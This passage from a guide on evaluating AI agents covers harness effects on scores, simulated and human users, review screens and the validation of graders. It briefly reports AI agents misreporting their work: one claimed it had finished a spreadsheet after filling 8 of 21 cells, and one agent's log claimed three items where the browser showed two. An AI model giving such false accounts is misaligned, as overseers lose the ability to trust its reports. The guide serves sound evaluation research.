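If the airline had used only X, it would have chosen model B, and if it had used only Y, it would have chosen A. With each model in its better harness, A leads by 70% to 64%. The grid also shows how well a pair fits together:

*fit* = *pair's score* − *model's average* − *harness's average* + *overall average*

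For model A in harness Y, this is 70 − 65 − 66 + 64 = 3 points, so the pair does better than we would expect from the separate strengths of the model and the harness.

The variance of the four scores is 14, which splits exactly into 1 from the model averages, 4 from the harness averages and 9 from the fit values. The pairing of model and harness matters more here than either one alone, so it is misleading to name a better model without naming the harness.

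### What the harness studies found

Zhang and colleagues argue that, for long tasks and models of similar strength, the choice of harness often matters more than the choice of model. In their best-known example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SEAL, a standard harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code. By comparison, six leading models in SEAL differed by only 4.9 points.

Four other studies from 2026 allow the same comparison. One is the study of coding agents by Zheng and colleagues. *SWE-Serve* covers programming tasks on software that runs language models. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, uses tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench. *Harness-Bench*, by Yao, Tan and colleagues, uses office and software tasks with results that code can check. The table gives the gap in points between the highest and lowest score.

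| Benchmark | Design | Gap between harnesses, same model | Gap between models, same harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | One model in two harnesses; six models in one | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| SWE-Serve | Two models, each in a shared harness and its maker's own; 53 tasks, three runs each | 1.9 and 5.7 | 0 in the shared harness |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | Seven harnesses, three models; 350 tasks, three runs each | 10.2 to 24.3 | 17.8 to 33.0 |
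| Terminal-Bench Pro | Three harnesses, two models; 50 tasks, one run each | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Harness-Bench | Seven harnesses, ten models; 274 general tasks, one run each | 5.0 to 39.2 | 10.9 to 45.6 |

In these results, whether the harness matters more than the model depends on which ones are compared. The harness mattered more on SWE-bench Pro, where the six models were nearly tied. In Claw-SWE-Bench, where one of the three models was clearly stronger, the choice of model made the larger difference with most harnesses. The gap between harnesses also tends to grow with the number tested, since seven harnesses are more likely than two to include one that works very badly with a particular model. The 39.2-point gap in Harness-Bench comes from Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. For the other nine models, the gap was at most 9.5 points.

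The small gaps that Vats and Golev found conflict less with the other studies than they appear to. With 50 tasks, each task is worth two points, and the 95% interval for their largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points. Their data therefore can't rule out gaps as large as those in most of the other studies. They also removed one difference between the three harnesses by giving them nearly the same system prompt and the same written procedures, whereas Zheng and colleagues kept each harness's own prompts.

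Vats and Golev's main finding was a large difference in token use between harnesses. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used 28,000.

If Goose's figure is complete, each of its turns averaged only about 750 tokens. That is very little for an agent that normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn, so part of the gap may come from how Goose counts tokens. Vats and Golev also list differences in counting among the likely causes. Other studies found smaller but still large differences in cost. In Claw-SWE-Bench, running GLM 5.1 on all 350 bugs cost $86 in GenericAgent and $525 in nanobot. GenericAgent solved 62.9% of the bugs, and nanobot solved 68.7%.

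### Whether any harness is best

The best harness for a model is not always the one its maker supplies. On SWE-Serve, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent, a small harness meant for any model. Both scored lower in their makers' harnesses, GPT-5.6 Sol with 73.6% in Codex and Opus 5 with 69.8% in Claude Code. These drops amount to about one and three of the 53 tasks, respectively, so they are weak evidence that the makers' harnesses are worse and no evidence that they are better. In Harness-Bench, Codex ranked sixth of seven harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol on general tasks, but first on the 26 tasks involving images or other media.

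No harness in Harness-Bench was best for all ten models. OpenCode had the highest average score for three of them, Goose and Codex for two each, and OpenClaw, Claude Code and Hermes Agent for one each. In Claw-SWE-Bench, Hermes Agent came first with all three models. A harness that does best on one benchmark with a few models may therefore not do best on other benchmarks or with other models.

Yao and colleagues also measured what an airline would gain by choosing a separate harness for each model. They made the choices on one part of the tasks, then compared the results on the remaining tasks with those of the best single harness. Separate harnesses raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by no more than 0.14 points either way. Once a tester has a good shared harness, choosing one for each model brings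 a small benefit on average, though it can still prevent a very bad pairing such as Qwen in Goose.

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, covers 52,168 trajectories. It tested each of four harnesses with several models on six benchmarks. The ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the benchmark. OpenCode had the best overall result, but the order of the other three depended on which models and benchmarks the average included.

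Zhang and colleagues also separate solving a task from finishing properly, and they found that the two measures can favor different harnesses for the same model. A run finishes properly if it ends normally and leaves something the grader can assess, whether or not the work is correct. Suppose 40 of the airline agent's 50 runs finish properly, and 30 of those are correct. In three of the other ten, the agent changed the right booking before the software crashed. The usual success rate is then 33 out of 50, or 66%, while 80% of runs finish properly and 60% do both. If many runs end abnormally, the airline should first look for a fault in the harness or its connection to the model, because a better model may not help.

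### Time limits as a cause of harness gaps

Time limits can make a harness score poorly just because it is slow, as happened to Terminus-2 when compared with Codex on Terminal-Bench. Buchanan and colleagues found that at the normal limits on version 2.1, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, and GPT 5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, which turns a 15-minute limit into eight hours, the 20-point gap closed almost completely and the 30-point gap shrank to 5.

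Under the normal time limit, the test measured how much an agent could do before time ran out. That depends on the model's ability, but also on how much text it writes, how quickly the provider's servers respond, how many extra calls the harness makes and how long commands take. The share of failures caused by time limits ranged from 18% in Gemini CLI to 68% in Claude Code, although these harnesses ran different sets of models.

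Time limits can't explain every gap. In Claw-SWE-Bench, where each run could last an hour, the largest gap was 24.3 points, between Hermes Agent at 62.8% and GenericAgent at 38.5%, both with Qwen 3.6-flash. GenericAgent's runs lasted 321 seconds on average, so at most 9% of them could have lasted the full hour. Even if all of those had succeeded with more time, GenericAgent would have reached only about 47%, so most of its failures had other causes.

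Whether to keep a strict time limit depends on what the test is meant to show. A customer in a chat window won't wait an hour for a new flight, so a test of the airline's product should take speed into account. A test of what a model can do should have a limit long enough that few runs reach it. If the agent doesn't know the limit, the tester can use one set of long runs for both, by recording when each run finished and counting how many had succeeded after one minute, five minutes and so on.

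Step limits don't solve the problem. Vats and Golev note that one turn can involve different numbers of model calls in different harnesses, and that they could not set a turn limit for OpenCode. Token limits track cost more closely, but they favor harnesses that send shorter prompts.

### Harnesses that do the model's work

A shared harness can also hide differences between models by doing the hard parts itself. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in ComtradeBench, which tests how well agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the cleaned records. In the original harness, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, while a script that used no language model scored 96.8.

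The harness's code was handling the retries, the duplicates and the submission. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined three levels of help.

- **L0:** the harness does all the difficult work, and the model fills in a few blanks, such as which query to run.
- **L1:** the harness fetches the pages and writes the final file. When the service fails, the model decides whether to retry or skip.
- **L2:** the model handles everything, including the final submission.

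They ran seven models at L0 and L2 on a task with duplicate records, five times each, and compared the submissions with the true records. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Model | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The seven models' submissions were byte-for-byte identical at L0, but their scores ranged from 0 to 1 once the models had to do the work.

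Giving the model more freedom does not automatically make a better test. Llama collected about 83% of the records at L1, but its L2 submissions in the main experiment were empty, so its L2 score of zero reflects trouble submitting results more than trouble collecting them. Zhang and colleagues left out another task because it required the model to write out 750 rows, more than fit in one submission. At L1, by contrast, the models' only decision was whether to skip, and none did in 120 runs, so that decision couldn't be used to distinguish them.

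The proposed rule is that the model must make every decision the test is meant to measure. Suppose the airline's harness looks up the ticket type and blocks changes to basic economy bookings. Its score can support the claim that the whole system follows the fare rules, which may be all the airline needs, but not the claim that the model follows them. An easy way to find this problem is to replace the model with a simple script and see how well the script does.

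τ-bench, the customer service test, has a milder version of the problem. It comes with four harnesses, and Zhang and colleagues ran three models in each. Changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. Zhang and colleagues treat the size of the effect as a rough estimate because they used 15 tasks and one run of each.

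### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 places agents in unfamiliar interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal, so they have to learn from the results of their actions. ARC Prize, the organization behind it, publishes scores for a standard harness and for one adapted to a provider's models.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
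| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newer model's 100% comes from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and its 70.3% comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), which quotes ARC Prize.

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Using the adapted harness cut the cost of testing GPT-6 Astra from $26,000 to $19,000, perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

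OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this over an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reported that the model scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI reran the test with the reasoning kept and argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

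Both positions are reasonable because they concern different claims. The 100% score shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these puzzles when it keeps its reasoning, as it could in a real product. The 70.3% score allows a comparison with other models under the same restrictions. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapted harness preserves the model's own reasoning and, unlike the L0 harness in ComtradeBench, doesn't solve any part of the task. But comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with a rival's score in the standard harness would be unfair, because the rival might also improve if it could keep its reasoning.

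## Including users: simulated users, human testers and the screens they use

A customer who wants an earlier flight knows things the agent doesn't, such as which trip they mean and how they want to pay. They may change their mind when they hear the price, and the airline's policy requires the agent to get their explicit approval before changing the booking. To test an agent on this work, the airline needs a simulated user or human tester who can answer questions, object and approve changes.

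The cheapest way to stand in for a user is to script the customer's messages in advance. Suppose the second message is "Yes, go ahead," because the writer expected the agent to offer a flight first. If the agent instead asks which of two bookings the customer means, the reply makes no sense. If the agent offers the wrong flight, the scripted reply still accepts it. A script can branch, but its writer then has to foresee every question an agent might ask.

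### A conversation in τ-bench

τ-bench has a language model improvise the customer's side. In an airline example from Yao and colleagues, the customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids. A run goes as follows.

1. The simulated user's hidden instruction gives the customer's identity, request and preferences, and sometimes a fallback. One retail customer wants to return a bottle and exchange two other items, and will take whichever saves more money if the shop allows only one.
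2. The agent receives the policy and the tools. It has to ask for everything else or look it up.
3. The two exchange messages. The simulated user never sees the tool calls, so it has to take the agent's word for what they returned. The agent should refuse the change and can then offer to cancel the reservation and book a new one.
4. When the simulated user has nothing more to ask, it sends a stop signal and the run ends.
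5. The grader makes its usual two checks, on the final database and on the agent's messages. Here the correct database has the old reservation canceled and the new one booked.

Yao and colleagues wanted each instruction to allow only one correct outcome. They tested each one with a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the transcripts and rewrote the instruction until they found no more ambiguities, such as a missing payment method.

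They also tested the agent without the policy. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on retail tasks. Common sense is apparently enough for most of the retail tasks an agent passes, so the airline tasks are the better test of following rules.

### Customers with tools of their own

In technical support, customers have to carry out some of the steps themselves. The successor test, τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds a telecom service desk where the simulated user has a mock phone and 30 tools for reading and changing its settings. The agent can look up the account and turn on roaming, but only the user can switch off airplane mode.

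Barres and colleagues build each telecom task from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that fix it and a check that the fix worked. Combining the faults gives 2,285 possible tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. At the end of a task, the grader runs the checks, such as whether the phone has service.

This design can separate an agent's ability to solve a problem from its ability to guide someone through it. When the agent controlled both sets of tools and had no user, the success rate was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Some of that difference could come from the simulated user, which sometimes makes mistakes that prevent success.

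Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample for such mistakes. The reviewers found at least one in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Mistakes that made the task impossible appeared in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The phone probably helps in telecom because the simulated user can read its real status instead of inventing an answer. But the retail and telecom samples had only 50 conversations each, so the difference in serious mistakes between them is just three conversations.

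Discarding failed runs doesn't remove the problem. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated user separately from the agent and finds that the simulated user broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of the successful τ-bench runs. In the airline case, a simulated user that volunteers its ticket type too early could let an agent pass without looking it up.

The way the user communicates also affects how well agents perform. Sierra's announcement of τ³-bench, the current version, describes simulated callers who interrupt, have accents and phone from noisy places. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions. They often failed because they misheard a name or an email address and then couldn't find the customer's account.

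### Simulated users compared with real people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It scored higher with most general-purpose models than with people.

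The simulated users were easier to serve than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated users tended to supply names, order numbers and dates at once, whereas a person might just say they need help with a return. They also complained less when something went wrong. More capable models did not reliably simulate users more realistically.

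Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. On 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two agents are tested with different simulated users, a nine-point gap between their scores could therefore be due entirely to that difference.

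They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of these tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of the Americans' runs, compared with an average of 50% with simulated users, which was set by the choice of tasks. The overall gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated user, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

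Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. Seshadri and colleagues set each task's difficulty from five simulated runs, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five 33% of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%.

The simulation also fit some people worse than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 points. The airline would not have seen these gaps if it had tested its agent with a single simulated customer.

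The human results are also limited, because the participants were acting out someone else's request. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed runs with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone in 62.2% of the human runs and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the people may have misread their instructions, which is a different problem from a real customer being vague. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that neither role-playing nor simulated users can decide they don't want the product after all, because that choice is fixed in their instructions.

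### Making simulated users more realistic

Telling the model to act more like a person can make it a less realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues wrote such a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulated user's habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its success rates matched those of human users less closely.

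Detailed profiles of individual users have worked better. For *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), 107 people held 909 conversations with AI assistants about math problems or documents they were writing. Giving a simulated user a profile of each person's knowledge and writing habits raised the rank correlation between ratings based on simulated conversations and people's own ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for math and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. But the researchers drew each profile from that person's real conversation, so the method needs human data first. The study also measured agreement on ratings, not on whether an agent completed a task with tools.

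Another approach is to train the simulated user on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants do substantially worse with simulated users trained this way, and treats this as a sign of greater realism. But a lower score doesn't by itself show that a simulated user is realistic. Zhou and colleagues found that all four specialized models they tested gave the agent lower success rates than people did, and they attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

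No single measure shows which simulated user is best. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that a good one should reproduce the overall success rate and also which conversations fail and why, and finds that different measures rank the methods differently. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) tests the measures themselves by sabotaging simulated users, for example by changing their goal or making them accept broken work. An airline could sabotage its own simulated customers in the same way and distrust any quality check they still pass.

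Comparisons made with the same simulated user may be more reliable than the success rates. *HAS-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents do better when a person can take part in the work, using four models in turn as the person on 60 tasks. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, taking part helped whichever model played the person. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank the same.

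### What people can judge from a screen

Human testers are expensive. The SimulatorArena conversations cost about $10,000, and a simulated version costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation. What testers can judge depends on the screen they use.

| Screen | What it lets people judge | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Whether the agent understood them, and how much effort it took | The database, and usually the tool calls |
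| Side-by-side comparison | Which of two runs is better | Whether either one is good enough |
| Review screen | Where a finished run went wrong | Anything the agent failed to look for, and details that a summary leaves out |

A customer using a chat window can't tell whether the agent really changed the booking. Zhou and colleagues' participants rated as successful 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench's grader had marked as failures. The grader is sometimes too strict, but participants may also have believed an agent that was wrong. The paper's example screen includes the agent's tool calls, which neither a real customer nor τ-bench's simulated user would see, so the screen may also have affected participants' judgments.

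Small choices in a chat test change how people behave. Dou and colleagues let participants pick their own problem or topic, because assigning one at random led to shallow conversations. Even then, when two people worked on the same kind of document topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 41.9% of pairs. So a handful of testers is too few to rank similar agents.

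A side-by-side comparison makes small differences easier to see, but the order of the conversations can influence the choice. When Dou and colleagues had a model compare pairs of conversations, they ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time. An airline should do the same with human judges, and hide the agents' names. Because the judges are reading someone else's conversation, they can't say how tiresome the agent's questions were to answer.

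Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied review screens for an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 people at a large technology company supervised the agent on three tasks. On a question about the cost of aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed this, although the browser showed only two.

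The researchers then designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. The samples are small, but the result is a good reason not to choose a review screen by how confident people say it makes them. In an earlier comparison of three designs, people found the fewest errors with the one that focused most on the agent's process, and they often accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable.

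Testers can check a review screen by planting known errors and counting how many of those errors people catch. *AgentGUI* (2026) uses a good design for comparing two screens. Each of its eight participants answered questions about one run on each screen. The two runs were different so that participants couldn't rely on memory, and half started with one screen and half with the other.

### PULSE: ratings from people doing their own work

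In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) avoided role-play by studying people who were using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own projects. They ran their method, PULSE, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, on the OpenHands web platform. Each time the agent stopped work, the chat window prompted the user for a rating from one to five stars.

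The study covered more than 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions, but only about 5% of sessions got a rating, which left 1,747. To use the rest, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the rating from 15 features of a session, such as the user's tone and whether the agent pushed code to the project. They estimated the average rating for each version of the agent as

*estimate* = *R* + *λ* · (*U* − *L*)

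where *R* is the average real rating, *U* is the average predicted rating for unrated sessions, and *L* is the average predicted rating for rated ones. The weight *λ* (lambda) depends on how well the predictions track real ratings. Suppose people gave an average of 4.0 stars, and the model predicts 3.9 for those sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 4.0 + (3.7 − 3.9) = 3.8.

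The formula subtracts one set of predictions from another, so a constant error, such as always predicting half a star too high, cancels out. The predictions also don't have to be very good. Their correlation with real ratings was only 0.29, but they still made the confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average. The method assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike. They mostly were, but people who left ratings had sent more messages, and the formula can't detect unhappiness that doesn't show up in the 15 features.

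Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7 and about 8% higher than GPT-5. Showing users the agent's plan raised ratings by 3%. GPT-5 sessions had 32% fewer user messages and 16% fewer code pushes. Chen and colleagues think people were giving up, although fewer messages alone could mean that GPT-5 needed less help.

GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven matching kinds of work. The results differed most for writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower.

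Chen and colleagues report a negative correlation between the two sets of results, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of figures they list give about +0.3. With only seven pairs, and as few as 35 ratings behind some of them, none of these values is distinguishable from zero. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a benchmark lead did not reliably predict which model people preferred in OpenHands. Star ratings measure satisfaction, and a satisfied user may not have noticed a bug.

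### Creating the situation to test

Some behavior rarely comes up, even in a large collection of conversations. An airline may want to know what its agent does when a customer says that an airline employee promised a free change, but a month of logs might contain no such case.

In *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator creates the test situations. The environment simulates a household of five characters, and the evaluator is a language model that plays one of them. It checks 32 criteria, such as how a character reacts to a broken promise. For each one, the evaluator looks up the characters' relationships and recent events, plans a situation, and brings it about by talking and acting as any family member could. It then observes what the other character says and does. If there isn't enough evidence, it tries again.

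Ryu and colleagues compared this with two evaluators that could only read logs of ordinary sessions. All three used the same model and the same definitions of pass, fail and insufficient evidence.

| | Reads the log once | Searches the log | Creates the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a verdict, all criteria | 56% | 54% | 92% |
| Reached a verdict, conflict and broken rules | 19% | 22% | 100% |
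| Agreed with human labels, all criteria | 33% | 40% | 70% |
| Caught the failures that people had labeled | 8% | 32% | 60% |

Much of the log readers' low agreement comes from situations missing from the logs rather than poor judgment, because a verdict of insufficient evidence counted as disagreement. The active evaluator still missed 40% of the failures. It was weakest on memory, agreeing with people only 33% of the time, because the evidence was spread over a long history.

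An evaluator that takes part in the conversation can also supply the behavior it is meant to test, and Ryu and colleagues reject any plan in which it would. In the airline's version, the simulated user could agree to a flight, mention being in a hurry, and wait to see whether the agent still lists the details and asks for confirmation. The simulated user must not ask, "Do you need me to confirm?"

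Such a test shows how the agent behaves when the situation arises, but not how often it arises. If the agent skips the confirmation in 20% of these staged conversations and 5% of real customers are in a hurry, about 1% of real conversations would involve a hurried customer and a skipped confirmation, assuming real hurried customers behave like the staged ones.

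## Grading what the agent did

Suppose the airline stages the conversation with the hurried customer, and the agent offers a flight and changes the booking. Code can confirm that the right booking changed, but it can't easily check whether the agent listed the details first or whether the customer's "sure, whatever" counts as an explicit yes. The airline therefore needs more than one kind of grader.

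### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | What it examines | Airline example | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The records left in the environment | The right booking changed and no other did | Passes a run that broke a rule along the way |
| Tests | How something the agent built behaves | A refund calculator gives the right amounts for new bookings | Passes work that handles only the tested cases |
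| Model with a rubric (written criteria) | Messages, screenshots and actions | The agent explained a refusal correctly | Accepts a false claim of success, or rejects sound work |
| Human review | The same material | The agent handled an upset customer sensibly | Reviewers disagree, get tired and cost a lot |

Code should check anything that depends on a recorded fact, because it costs little to run and normally gives the same result every time. Other qualities need judgment. Anthropic began its evaluations of Claude Code with narrow behaviors such as concision and file edits, and later added over-engineering. Code can count lines and compare files, but whether a program is over-engineered depends on what the task required.

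A judge also needs the right evidence. In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a harness for computer-use agents that checks its own progress. Its checker can read files, command output and web addresses as well as screenshots. They compared it with a screenshot-only checker on 354 desktop runs, using the verdict of OSWorld's own grader as the ground truth. The checker with access to files accepted 81% of the successful runs, and the screenshot-only checker accepted 67%. Both wrongly accepted failed runs at about the same rate, and the published figures imply that more than a quarter of the runs each one accepted had failed.

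Wu and colleagues also reviewed 100 disagreements between the two checkers over intermediate steps. The file-based checker was right in 63, the screenshot-based checker was right in 31, and the other 6 were unclear. The file-based checker erred when it read outdated information or matched something that only resembled the goal. A grader that uses both kinds of evidence can catch some of these mistakes.

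On websites, the requests the browser sends are also useful evidence. A screenshot of search results may not show whether the agent set a price limit, but the request usually does. *WebRetriever* uses code to remove irrelevant requests, then gives its judge the rest along with the task, the agent's actions and the final screenshot. The judge agrees with people on about 90% of runs.

When several graders score one run, the tester must decide which can overrule the others. *How to evaluate an AI agent when several answers can be correct*, by alokrm, recommends that a favorable judgment should never cancel a failed mandatory check. If the agent changed the wrong booking, the run fails even if the agent explained itself politely. The guide also suggests writing down each task's starting facts, required outcome, permitted variation, forbidden behavior, and the evidence needed to decide before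 writing a sample answer.

### Outcome, path and partial credit

Grading the outcome is the sensible default, because most tasks have several good routes and a grader that demands one of them rejects the rest. The path matters in a few situations:

- A rule concerns the steps themselves, such as getting a yes before changing a booking.
- The agent can do harm that leaves no mark on the final state, such as opening another customer's records.
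- The claim is about effort. Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* measured how much work coding agents needed to use its transformers software library, as well as whether they got the right answer. Somebody improving a library wants to know if a change saves agents ten steps.
- The tester suspects that the agent passed without doing the task.

Even then, the grader should check for specific required or forbidden events and allow everything else to happen in any order. For the airline, it can require that the customer says yes before the agent makes the edit, and that the agent opens no other customer's records.

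Partial credit helps when the parts of a job are useful on their own. In one OSWorld task, the agent must enter the host cities of 21 academic conferences in a spreadsheet. Wu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent reported that it had finished when it had filled only 8 cells, and a built-in check then made it continue. A pass/fail grader would fail an agent with 8 correct cells and one with 20, whereas partial credit would give them 38% and 95%. Partial credit can therefore separate agents that pass the same number of tasks.

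Partial credit can hide harmful failures. Suppose a rebooking has two steps, canceling the old reservation and making the new one, and each earns half the credit. One agent completes both steps in 50 of 100 runs and does nothing in the others. Another cancels the old reservation every time and never books the new flight. Both average 50%, but the second agent has left 100 customers without a seat. A grader should give no credit for a step that is harmful if the rest of the task isn't completed, and the tester should report the percentage of runs that fully succeed alongside any average.

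Scoring each stage separately avoids some of this trouble. WebRetriever scores whether an agent reaches the right page separately from whether it extracts the right information, since an agent that finds the correct financial report may still copy the wrong figure.

### Validating a model used as judge

Before trusting a model's verdicts, the tester should compare them with people's:

1. Draw a random sample of runs from every agent in the comparison.
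2. Have two people label each run without seeing the judge's verdict, and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, the criteria need rewriting before anyone blames the judge.
3. Count false passes and false failures separately for each agent.
4. Use some labeled runs to improve the judge's instructions and the others for the final measurement.
5. Repeat the check whenever the judge's model, instructions or evidence changes.

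By itself, overall agreement with human graders is a poor summary of a judge's accuracy. If 90% of runs fail, a judge that rejects every run agrees with the graders 90% of the time.

Wu and colleagues checked their judge for web tasks on 150 human-labeled runs. The judge made 7 false passes and 14 false failures, so it matched the human labels on 129 runs, or 86%. Its measured success rate was only 4.7 points too low, because the 7 false passes offset half of the false failures. Wu and colleagues prefer a strict judge because too many false passes would inflate the scores.

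The 4.7 points do not carry over to another agent, however. The judge can make a false pass only on a failed run and a false failure only on a successful one, so the balance depends on how often the agent succeeds:

*judged rate* = *p* · (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) · *f*

Here *p* is the agent's true success rate, *m* is the share of successful runs that the judge rejects, and *f* is the share of failed runs that it accepts. Suppose half of the 150 runs were successes. Then *m* is 14/75, or 18.7%, and *f* is 7/75, or 9.3%. If *m* and *f* stay fixed, the same judge gives these results.

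| True success rate | Judged success rate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.7% | 3.7 points too high |
| 50% | 45.3% | 4.7 points too low |
| 80% | 66.9% | 13.1 points too low |

The judge scores the weak agent too high and the strong one too low, so the 60-point gap between them shrinks to 43. In practice, *m* and *f* will also vary from agent to agent. A judge that looks at screenshots will wrongly fail an agent more often if the agent leaves its evidence in files or takes an unusual route. The judge for Online-Mind2Web had this problem, and its scores more than doubled the gap between two agents.

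The 4.7-point figure is also very uncertain because the sample contains only 21 mistakes. The 95% interval runs from about 1 point too high to 11 points too low. StructAgent led the next-best harness on these web tasks by 1.3 points with one model and 0.6 with another, and these leads are far too small to establish with this judge. The judge was also the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, that powered some of the agents, so it may miss the same errors they do.

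A tester can correct for a judge's errors with the method PULSE uses for star ratings. Suppose the judge passes 60% of an agent's 1,000 runs. In a random sample of 100 of those runs, people pass 58 and the judge passes 52. The corrected estimate is 60 + (58 − 52) = 66%. People have to label a new sample for each agent because the judge's error can differ between agents.

### A worked example with spectra

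The November 2026 guide by Ghosh and colleagues uses a graphene task to show how to test a grader and then read its results. In the task, a physics lab wants an agent to analyze Raman spectra, which are graphs of the light a sample scatters.

The builders adapted the task from Terminal-Bench and made eight synthetic spectra with known answers. Before testing any model, they tested the grader and found that a script could get the right ratio every time without fitting a curve.

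The ratio was weak evidence that the agent had fitted a curve, because a much easier calculation gives the same number. Fitting a curve also gives a peak's position and width, which can't be determined from the height alone. The added check on each peak's fitted values could therefore catch the shortcut from the output, without inspecting the agent's steps.

The lab ran six models three times on each task. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, failed 13 of its 24 runs, according to the Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드*. The records of the runs showed that the model produced no output file in 11 of those failures and a wrong fit in the other two. When it did produce a file, it was right 11 times out of 13. From the score alone, the lab might have concluded that the model was bad at fitting curves.

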